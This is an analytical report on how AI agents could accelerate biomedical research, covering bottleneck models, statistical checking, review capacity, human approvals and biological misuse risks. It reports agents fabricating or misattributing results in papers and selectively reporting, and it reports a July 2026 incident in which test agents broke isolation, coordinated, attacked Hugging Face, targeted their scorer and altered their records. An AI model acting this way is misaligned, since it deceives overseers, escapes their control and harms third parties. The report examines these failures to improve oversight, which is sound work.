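All these figures concern latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects that finish each year, can rise a great deal while latency hardly changes. A factory that goes from one assembly line to ten identical ones makes ten times as many cars, although each car takes as long as before.

Suppose an industry starts trials of 100 drugs a year. With a success rate of 7.9 per cent, about eight drugs a year reach approval. If AI agents supplied enough good candidates to start trials of 1,000 drugs a year, the industry would eventually get 79 approvals a year, ten times as many. It would also need about ten times as many patients and hospitals, and ten times as much money. If the agents instead doubled the success rate, the number of approvals would double without extra trials.

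But the extra drugs would arrive late. For the first 8.3 years, all approvals would come from drugs that were already in trials before the expansion. Over the first ten years, the industry would get about 200 approvals instead of 79, or 2.5 times as many. Over 20 years, it would get about six times as many. If the new drugs needed only three years of trials, the first decade would bring more than seven times as many approvals as without the expansion. Shorter trials therefore matter even if the only goal is more drugs, because approvals would rise sooner.

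As in the mouse lifespan tests, latency also limits how often scientists can build on their results. If each generation of drugs takes 8.3 years, scientists can complete only three generations in 25 years, however many drugs they test in each.

### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Doubling the number of researchers usually doesn't double the rate of progress. Some of them repeat one another's work, and the best projects already had people working on them. Economists often describe this with a power law:

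rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times faster. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only ten times faster, because 10 is the square root of 100. The table gives the gain for other values of λ.

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
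| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Nobody has reliably measured λ for biomedical research. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose while productivity fell, which could have at least two causes that are mixed together in the historical record. Researchers may increasingly get in one another's way, which means a low λ, or the remaining discoveries may be harder to make, which can happen even if λ is 1.

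A value of λ measured on people might not apply to AI copies. Copies can share results immediately, so they should duplicate less work, but they also tend to have the same ideas. λ must also vary with the task. It was probably close to 1 when 37,075 agents each read the records of a different clinical trial, but it would be much lower if they all tried to explain why one drug failed.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a model of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model includes both the loss from working in parallel ("stepping on toes") and the growing difficulty of new discoveries ("fishing out"). They calculate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would require the world's total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade.

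The required increase in research effort depends heavily on λ. In a simple version of such a model, where effort would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires effort to increase roughly 850-fold if λ is 1 and 25,000-fold if it is 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a much larger increase than either figure. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows five-fold a year for ten years once AI matches human researchers, which is about a ten-million-fold increase in total.

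If that forecast is right, diminishing returns of this kind would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. But the forecast covers only thinking, and research also needs experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by supposing that experiments and equipment raise the required effort another tenfold, to 10,000-fold. This assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments.

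### When laboratories are the scarce input

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the opposite assumption with a research process that has two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI writes the summaries instantly, people still have to do the pipetting before they can write the next paper. The two steps are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

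A simple formula describes such a process. Let A be AI effort and L laboratory capacity, both equal to 1 today:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/L)

If A grows without limit and L stays at 1, the term 0.5/A approaches zero, so output at most doubles. The table shows what happens if laboratories also grow.

| AI effort (A) | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 10 |
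| 100 | 1.98 | 5.8 | 18 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 6 | 20 |

Once A reaches 10, tripling the laboratories raises output far more than any further increase in AI. These results depend on the weights of 0.5, which are only illustrative. If the laboratory weight were 0.1 instead, unlimited AI could raise output tenfold without any new laboratories.

This is the same arithmetic as the formula for total time. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to laboratory work, making the thinking infinitely fast only doubles the project's speed. Companies can build more laboratories, but this mostly increases the number of experiments scientists can run at once, because human cells can't be made to divide ten times faster. The table is therefore a better guide to how many results scientists get each year than to how soon they get any particular one.

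### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied this problem for the whole economy and calls the steps that hold back the rest "weak links". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces such models to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones developed the idea in 2011. He and two colleagues later argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

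Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person today has 100 million times more transistors on their desk than someone in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because people still decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Similarly, the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending kept falling (Eroom's law) even as genome sequencing became vastly cheaper.

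Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and considers it quite possible that economic growth will accelerate. But he argues that the large gains will be delayed because people must first automate the great majority of the weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on his essay, takes this to mean that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

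In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have historically improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve quickly. Tasks that stay with people continue to improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that the economy will grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a much lower figure from their work, in which AI makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. These figures are for the whole economy, so they don't predict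 the pace of medicine, but they show how much such forecasts depend on assumptions about bottlenecks.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the more powerful intelligence turns out to be, the more easily it will get around obstacles, so if it overcomes one bottleneck, it will probably overcome others too. The review still gives explosive growth this century only about even odds, even if AI automates nearly all work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

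Forethought gives more specific reasons why a shortage of experiments might hold back research less than the simple formula implies. Agents could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the most informative experiments. They could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People whose desk work AI had taken over could do laboratory work directed by AI scientists, and robots could later replace them.

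These replies are strong where the scarce input is staff or equipment. Investors would have good reason to pay for more laboratories if each new one produced valuable results, so L would not stay at 1 for long. Better-designed experiments also act as extra capacity, because a laboratory needs half as many if each one yields twice as much information. The case for simulation is weaker for now, because today's virtual cells often predict no better than simple formulas. Extra capacity doesn't help where the scarce input is time, such as the wait to see whether a drug causes cancer after five years.

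The disagreement is about what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. In the formula above it is 0.5, and whenever it is below 1, output has a ceiling if laboratories don't grow. If it were exactly 1, with equal weights, output would be the square root of A times L, and 10,000 times as much thinking with fixed laboratories would produce 100 times as much progress instead of twice as much. No study appears to have measured this elasticity for biomedical research, so we can't tell from the models which result is closer to the truth.

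### Why Amodei expects ten times and not a hundred

Amodei estimates, without a formal model, that biology could move ten times faster. He reasons that a few discoveries matter most, talent is scarce and much of the work can be done in parallel. These reasons correspond to parts of the models above. He doubts a hundredfold gain because some discoveries have to wait for others and scientists must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

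Amodei is open to the idea of making 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that anyone could make 100 years of progress in one, even though both would require at least a hundredfold speedup. The difference makes sense if developing a new technique takes some minimum amount of time. Suppose a technique needs at least six consecutive rounds of experiments, each lasting three months. It would take at least 18 months to develop, so no technique begun at the start of a year would be ready by its end. In ten years, scientists could complete six generations of techniques one after another, with hundreds of separate projects in each.

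The history of CRISPR gives a rough test. Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in 2023. Between those dates, scientists learned to splice genes, sequence DNA and read the whole genome of a bacterium, then discovered what CRISPR does in bacteria and turned it into an editing tool. Including the treatment, these six successive steps took 70 years.

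At ten times the speed, the six steps would take seven years, or an average of 14 months each. That seems possible for the laboratory steps, since many of the experiments took days or weeks. The last step, from editing tool to approved treatment, took 11 years and would have to be done in 13 months. But in the sickle-cell trial, treatment counted as a success only if the patient went at least 12 months in a row without a severe pain crisis, and the doctors also had to recruit patients and prepare their edited cells. At a hundred times the speed, the whole 70 years of work would take about eight months, which is less time than that one trial needed. The example supports Amodei's view that latency rules out a hundredfold gain, and it suggests that even a tenfold gain would be difficult for the step that reaches patients.

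His claim about talent is harder to check. The United States has about 500,000 life scientists. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed, as much as a hundred million. If λ is 0.5 and laboratories keep up, adding the copies to the existing scientists would make progress about 4.6 to 14 times faster. Tenfold falls within this range, but the calculation is crude. It may underestimate the gain because one fast researcher duplicates less work than ten slow ones, or overestimate it because copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas.

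Amodei observes that many great discoveries came from small, cheap projects. If that is typical, the most important discoveries depend little on laboratories, and more intelligence could achieve a lot before it ran short of experiments. The timelines from the eight Vienna respondents suggest otherwise, because their projects could not have become even four times faster with experiments at today's pace. But those were mostly ordinary research projects, while Amodei is writing about inventing new techniques.

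Hebenstreit and colleagues also arrive at a factor of ten, but this does not confirm Amodei's figure. They estimate how much sooner one imaginary project with only three months of biological waiting would finish, while he estimates how much faster a whole field would make major discoveries. A field could make ten times as many discoveries even if each took nearly as long as before. It could also fall short of that increase when projects finish ten times sooner, if there weren't enough good questions.

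MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic than Amodei about technology in general. They think that a century of progress in a decade, "or far more", is more likely than not. But they expect smaller gains in fields such as drug development that need slow or expensive experiments. They argue that the slowest fields don't limit the average, so the world could make a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none. Their forecast could therefore be right even if patients gain much less than Amodei predicts.

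Amodei's tenfold figure is more believable for discoveries than for treatments, at least within his 5 to 10 years. A new technique can spread to other laboratories within months and speed up their work, while a new drug has to go through trials. For most diseases, unless trials became several times shorter, the treatments reaching patients in the first decade would come largely from drugs already in development when powerful AI arrived. The delay would be longer for ageing, because treatments for it take even longer to test.

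## Checking results and supervising the agents

Producing ten times as many findings means checking ten times as many. False findings waste laboratory time and can lead to trials of drugs that cannot work. People also need to know what the agents are doing, because agents sometimes misreport their work and, in July 2026, hundreds of them attacked another company's computers.

### How false findings multiply

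Suppose agents test a million hypotheses about which drugs affect which genes, and 1,000 of them are true. Their test has 80 per cent power (it detects 80 per cent of real effects) and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the usual standard in biology. The agents will find 800 of the real effects, but they will also report 5 per cent of the 999,000 false hypotheses as true, or 49,950. Only about 1 in 63 of their findings will be true.

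A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would give 800 true findings and 999 false ones. But the stricter test needs about 2.2 times as many samples to keep the same statistical power. Scientists could instead keep the original test and repeat it with new samples on the findings that pass.

| Tests passed | True findings | False findings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
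| Two at 5% | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |
| Three at 5% | 512 | 125 | 80% |
| One at 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |

Repeating a test removes only the errors due to chance. If a compound glows and the instrument records the glow as a response from the cells, the compound will pass every time.

The quality of the hypotheses matters as much as the number of tests. A scientist who tests 1,000 well-chosen hypotheses, of which 100 are true, gets 80 true findings and 45 false ones. When testing takes little effort, agents have less reason to choose hypotheses carefully. Even if they chose as well as the scientist, a million tests would produce 80,000 true findings and 45,000 false ones, and few laboratories could repeat that many experiments.

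*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports a simulation in which 2,000 hypotheses were tested at the 5 per cent level and 41 per cent of the findings were false. At least one in 15 of the hypotheses must have been true for the share to be that low, a far higher proportion than in the example above. The paper proposes software that sets a much stricter threshold for each test, starting at 0.027 per cent in one worked example.

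### When agents choose the analysis

These rates hold only if the agent settles on its hypothesis and method before it sees the results. An agent that tries many analyses and reports the best one can find an apparent effect in almost any data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four leading AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 5 per cent. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because the data had also influenced which analyses they ran.

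Asking for a compelling finding encourages this behaviour, but agents can also produce biased results when asked to be rigorous. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and instructions but opposing beliefs, for example that coffee is good or bad for health. (Zou also leads the Virtual Biotech project.) Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. The pro-coffee agents reported more favourable effects than the anti-coffee agents. Agents that believed in a link between gut bacteria and body weight reported larger effects than sceptical ones. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, the agents disagreed even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

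People who read only the final reports would have had trouble noticing this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and when human experts judged a sample of 40, most of them found none in 31. Human researchers have the same weakness. Teams with opposing views on immigration had already reached opposing conclusions from the same data. But each agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a company that wanted evidence for its drug could buy a thousand analyses for less than $2,000 and publish the most favourable one.

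One advantage of agents over people is that researchers can reset and rerun them. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the reported one if there were no real effect. They rerun the agent on many random portions of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often when the result looks good as it does overall, they double the p-value. A p-value of 0.03 would become 0.06 and no longer pass the 5 per cent threshold. In simulations, this brought the false-positive rate back to nearly 5 per cent. The method requires many extra runs, and it cannot correct for a person who keeps changing the instructions until the agent gives an answer they like.

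### Papers written by agents

Agents can also misreport what they did. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to 15 of their papers in physics, chemistry and computing. Nine AI agents then each wrote a paper on every proposed study, and an AI judge checked the papers against conditions the scientists had set. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The judge failed 114 for lack of integrity, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

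One bad answer was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 that failed may otherwise have been sound. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. The newest models may therefore be improving quickly, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers against the agents' files. Of the numbers that lacked support, about four in five were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, measurement or run. In a drug programme, such a mistake could credit one compound with another's safety results. These errors are hard to catch automatically because the numbers exist in the files. A program that only searches for the numbers would accept 87 to 95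 per cent of the errors.

The researchers wrote a better program that also compares the context of each number. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined. Most of the others were also correct. The researchers also had a judge from another company regrade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many of them as the first judge had, so the figure of 114 depends partly on which judge graded the papers.

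Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study of selective reporting. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned doing so. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researcher corrected for this selection.

Developers of AI scientists select results too. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote three papers for a workshop, one of which met the workshop's standard. People picked the most promising ideas, experiments and papers along the way. The developers acknowledge that without this help, the system would have had to write more papers, at greater cost, to get the same three.

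### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do good research as well as report it honestly. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

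The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, and each found something of minor interest. But the agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

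The agents seemed honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their main failing was poor judgement. In medicine, this could mean dropping a good drug target because of one badly designed cell experiment, an error that a check for fabricated data would not reveal.

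The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models might do better. The questions came from machine learning, where agents can run an experiment in minutes or hours and try again. An agent with poor judgement would waste far more time in biology, where one experiment can take weeks.

### Why copies make poor independent reviewers

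The cheapest way to check an agent's work is to have another copy of the same model review it. This catches careless slips, but copies tend to miss the same flaws, and even different models make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models were more likely to agree when wrong if they came from the same company or were more accurate, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

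Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models gains from its size. The calculation uses φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges, and k, the number of judges:

effective independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such models could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The correlation should be higher for copies of one model. If it were 0.9, a hundred copies would be worth 1.1 votes.

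Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, which is very different from reviewing a cancer study. But the pattern also appears in specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

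Agreement between AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had Gemini and Claude grade papers written by AI. The researchers took the correlation of 0.907 between the two models' scores as validation of automated review, but two reviewers with the same blind spots would also agree.

Copies aren't always lenient with their own work. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write doctors' notes, one model listed possible errors in the notes, and then it and a second model tried to refute each item. The first model rejected 90.6 per cent of its own proposals, and the second rejected 81.3 per cent of them. Both models had instructions to refute whatever they reasonably could, which suggests that clear instructions can overcome a tendency to approve, though they cannot give a model knowledge it lacks.

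A different kind of check may help more than another AI's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers replaced one judge on a panel of seven AI judges with a separate verification procedure. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on questions where the panel had split four to three. In biology, the equivalent would be a new measurement or an independent dataset.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

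Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the method of analysis before seeing the results. An agent can write such a plan in minutes, so preregistration adds almost no delay when the data don't exist yet. It works less well with old data, because the model may have been trained on papers about the same patients. A strict plan also doesn't cover unexpected findings. Scientists can still explore the data for these, but they need new data to confirm them, which can take months or years to collect.

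Scientists can avoid some of that wait by hiding part of a dataset from the agents until the final test. This reduces statistical power. If a full dataset gives a test 80 per cent power, half of it gives only 51 per cent, so the agents would miss almost half of the real effects. The hidden data also become a less reliable check with repeated use. If 1,000 agents each test a false idea on them, about 50 will pass by luck, and agents that see which ideas passed can adjust their next ideas to fit the hidden data.

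Independent replication is the strongest remedy but usually the slowest, because a second laboratory needs about as long as the first. Two laboratories could run the experiment at the same time, but they would then duplicate the negative results too. In the example of a million hypotheses, repeating only the positive results takes 50,750 extra tests and doubles the wait, while running every test in both laboratories at once takes a million extra tests and adds no wait. Repeating only the positive results is clearly better for a cheap test on cells, but for a three-year mouse study, running both at once may be worth the extra cost.

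Agents cannot yet take over much of this work. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published results in 12 fields by writing and running simulations. The best agent fully reproduced about 14 per cent of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. The agents often built plausible models but were weakest at checking whether those models were right.

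*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, and that this is particularly dangerous in biomedicine. It recommends that agents try to disprove a claim before anyone publishes it. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a system that does this. For example, given the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal, an agent designs tests, one after another, that could refute it. The system combines the results to keep the overall false-positive rate within a set limit. Tests that use existing databases add little time and can eliminate weak ideas before they reach a laboratory.

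### How much people can read

Suppose 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had at work in August 2026, each file one report a day. If 100 reviewers read 20 reports each, they cover 2,000, or about 7 per cent. If the same fault is present in ten of the day's reports, the chance that none of the ten is among those they read is:

(1 − 2,000/30,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So reviewers miss the fault about half the time, even if they recognise it whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they miss it 71 per cent of the time. They miss a fault in a single report 93 per cent of the time. But reading at random works well for common problems. If 100 reports contain the fault, the reviewers will almost certainly see at least one of them.

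A person who checks twenty reports in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, which is enough to judge whether a conclusion sounds reasonable but not to examine the data and code. Journal reviewers typically spend six hours on a paper. At that rate, 100 people working eight hours a day would read about 133 reports a day, and a fault present in ten reports would go unnoticed 96 per cent of the time.

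Hiring more reviewers helps only to a point. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in ten reports, the programme would need about 390 reviewers, each reading 20 reports a day. Reading every report would take 1,500 reviewers, all of whom would have to understand the biology. The programme could instead ask the agents for fewer reports. If 300 agents each summarised the work of 100 others, three reviewers could read almost a fifth of the summaries each day, but a summary can leave out the detail that would have revealed the fault.

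### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read everything and rerun the analysis. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes agents that check AI research by running the code as well as reading the paper. The agents agreed with human experts more than 80 per cent of the time and found 51 problems that the experts had missed.

An imperfect AI reviewer could make human reviewers much more effective. Suppose 1 per cent of the 30,000 daily reports, or 300, contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound reports. It would flag 240 faulty reports and 1,485 sound ones, or 1,725 in total. The 100 people could read all of those and find up to 240 faults a day, compared with about 20 if they read reports at random.

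They would also have time to check 275 reports that the AI reviewer had passed. They would find about one faulty report in this sample every two days, so within a few months they would have a fair idea of what the AI was missing. This matters because the 60 faults it misses each day are not random, and are likely to include the mistakes it shares with the agents.

The 80 per cent in this example is an assumption, and AI reviewers are often worse than people at judging quality. In *MLReplicate* (2026), automated reviewers accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI systems, and the human experts who then read those ten were much more critical. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, because it marks an answer correct when both make the same mistake. It also underrates stronger models, which is a problem for any plan to have cheap older models supervise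 new ones. Using a different model as the reviewer may help, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) could not separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

Accurate review only helps if the agents respond well to it. In the Kirgis study, another AI reviewed the agents' work for up to 15 rounds. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. A programme could prevent this by choosing the reviewers itself and giving people, not agents, the power to stop a project.

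All of this assumes that the agents are not trying to deceive the reviewers. Agents that pursue high scores over correct results may learn what reviewers miss, or interfere with the review.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Without instructions from any person, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to several of its servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

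The agents were trying to do well on the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. They then turned to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating, she said. Some also found ways to alter or delete the records of their own work. Ben Bernstein, of the security company Huntress, blamed the incident on about 200 impossible tasks. Instead of reporting failure, the agents got around the restrictions.

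Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning to examine. At one minute per message, the three researchers would have needed about seven weeks of eight-hour days for the messages alone. They therefore relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. Cotra told Axios that the team didn't believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't.

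OpenAI promised to restrict internet access, isolate agents more thoroughly, monitor their reasoning more closely and pause activity when staff could not quickly explain a security alert. It also slowed development of its most advanced models while strengthening its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Cotra thinks better security is necessary but not enough, because more capable agents with the same motives will look for new gaps. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

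### What carries over to medical research

The attack shows that agents can act together outside their task on a large scale. The estimates of human review above cover only accidental faults, but coordinated agents could hide faults from reviewers. Copies of a model share its inclinations as well as its errors, so if one copy is willing to cheat, many others probably are too. A medical programme would need to store its records where the agents cannot change them.

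Medical agents would also work towards scores, such as an ageing clock reading, cells' response in a screening test or an AI reviewer's verdict. Some of their tasks would also be impossible, since nobody knows in advance whether a dataset contains a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. If a programme rewards only positive results, its agents will have an incentive to fabricate them. Giving full credit for well-supported reports that an idea doesn't work could reduce that incentive.

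Isolating the agents would be harder than it was for OpenAI. Research agents need to search the literature, share results and order materials, so a programme could not simply cut them off from the internet and each other. Agents would routinely message each other, and staff would have to find the few suspicious messages among millions.

But the test was about hacking, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses in computer systems, which most medical tasks would not lead them to do. The attack was also entirely digital, whereas an unauthorised experiment would need materials, equipment and usually people, so staff would have more time to notice. The agents in the Kirgis study had internet access, a budget and a score to aim for, but did not cheat in any significant way. We can't estimate how often medical agents would misbehave from one attack in one company's tests, but the attack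 does make it unsafe to assume that they never would.

### Decisions kept for people

Even in the most advanced scenario that Hebenstreit and colleagues consider, people would sign off on ethics applications, step in when an experiment raises ethical questions and give final approval before publication. Existing laws and institutional rules also reserve other decisions for people. The table shows who usually makes these decisions and how this could slow the work.

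| Decision | Who usually decides | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on animals | A committee that weighs the harm against the likely benefit | Weeks to months for a new project |
| Experiments on people | An ethics committee, often a regulator, and each volunteer | Months before the first volunteer |
| Hazardous materials | A safety committee and the supplier, which may also screen for dangerous biology | Days to months |
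| Spending | A manager with a budget | Minutes for a small order, months for a new laboratory |
| Release of results | The scientists responsible, then usually a journal | Days for a preprint, months for a journal |

Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, according to figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. One approval would extend the fastest version of their hypothetical project from about 110 days to between 160 and 248. AI could prepare the application and check it for omissions, but committee members would still have to read and discuss it, and they would need to meet more often than they do now.

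Waiting for approval slows short tasks proportionally more than long ones. A one-day wait before a three-week experiment on human cells adds about 5 per cent to the time it takes. The same wait before every one-hour step of a computer analysis would make the analysis take 25 times as long. It therefore makes sense to let agents analyse data freely but require approval before they use animals, patients' samples, dangerous materials or large sums of money.

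Approvals also take people's time. If 1,000 agents each requested one experiment a day and each request took ten minutes to review, the programme would need about 21 people who did nothing else. If nearly all the requests were sensible, those people would probably start approving them without much thought. A committee could instead approve a whole series of experiments in advance, with limits on the number of animals, the doses, the materials and the cost. Agents could work quickly within those limits, and people could spend their time on requests to exceed them.

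Choosing the overall direction of research should cause less delay. Most of the eight researchers in the Vienna survey thought the need for people to set strategy would be a minor or insignificant limit on speed. A few people can decide in an afternoon to assign 10,000 agents to Alzheimer's disease. Deciding which of the resulting drugs to give to a volunteer takes longer, because someone has to examine the evidence for each one and take responsibility if it causes harm.

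## Biological misuse and laboratory safety

AI agents that can do the work of expert biologists could also help someone make a biological weapon. They could cause harm by accident too, for example by writing a protocol that injures the people who follow it. AI developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers have safeguards against these dangers, but most are voluntary, and all slow some legitimate research.

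### Why the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons

Scientists call knowledge or tools "dual use" when people can use them for both medicine and weapons. Virology is the clearest case. Many gene therapies, including the eye treatment ER-100, use a harmless virus to carry genes into cells. To improve these carriers, researchers study how viruses enter cells and avoid the immune system, and the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful. A model that predicts toxicity helps chemists discard dangerous drug candidates, but its scores also show which candidates are the most dangerous. Software that designs whole genomes might produce viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria, but it might also produce viruses that infect people.

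The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that AI and biotechnology tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to make a biological weapon. Running many AI copies is meant to reduce the same four things in medical research, so the danger is hard to separate from the benefit.

The danger varies greatly between projects. Reading old trial records or studying whether metformin delays disease produces almost nothing useful to an attacker. Work on vaccines, infections and gene therapy carries more risk, so safeguards could be strict there and light elsewhere.

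### How developers rate their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each define levels of biological danger and apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

| Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" | Give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
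| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind |

In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach the "High" level for biology and feared they could help even people with no scientific background, according to Fortune (2025). It began treating models as High the following month, as a precaution. OpenAI rates cybersecurity separately, and its *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, not biology.

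In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, although it says it cannot be fully confident either way. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts developing a new weapon and materially raise their chance of success.

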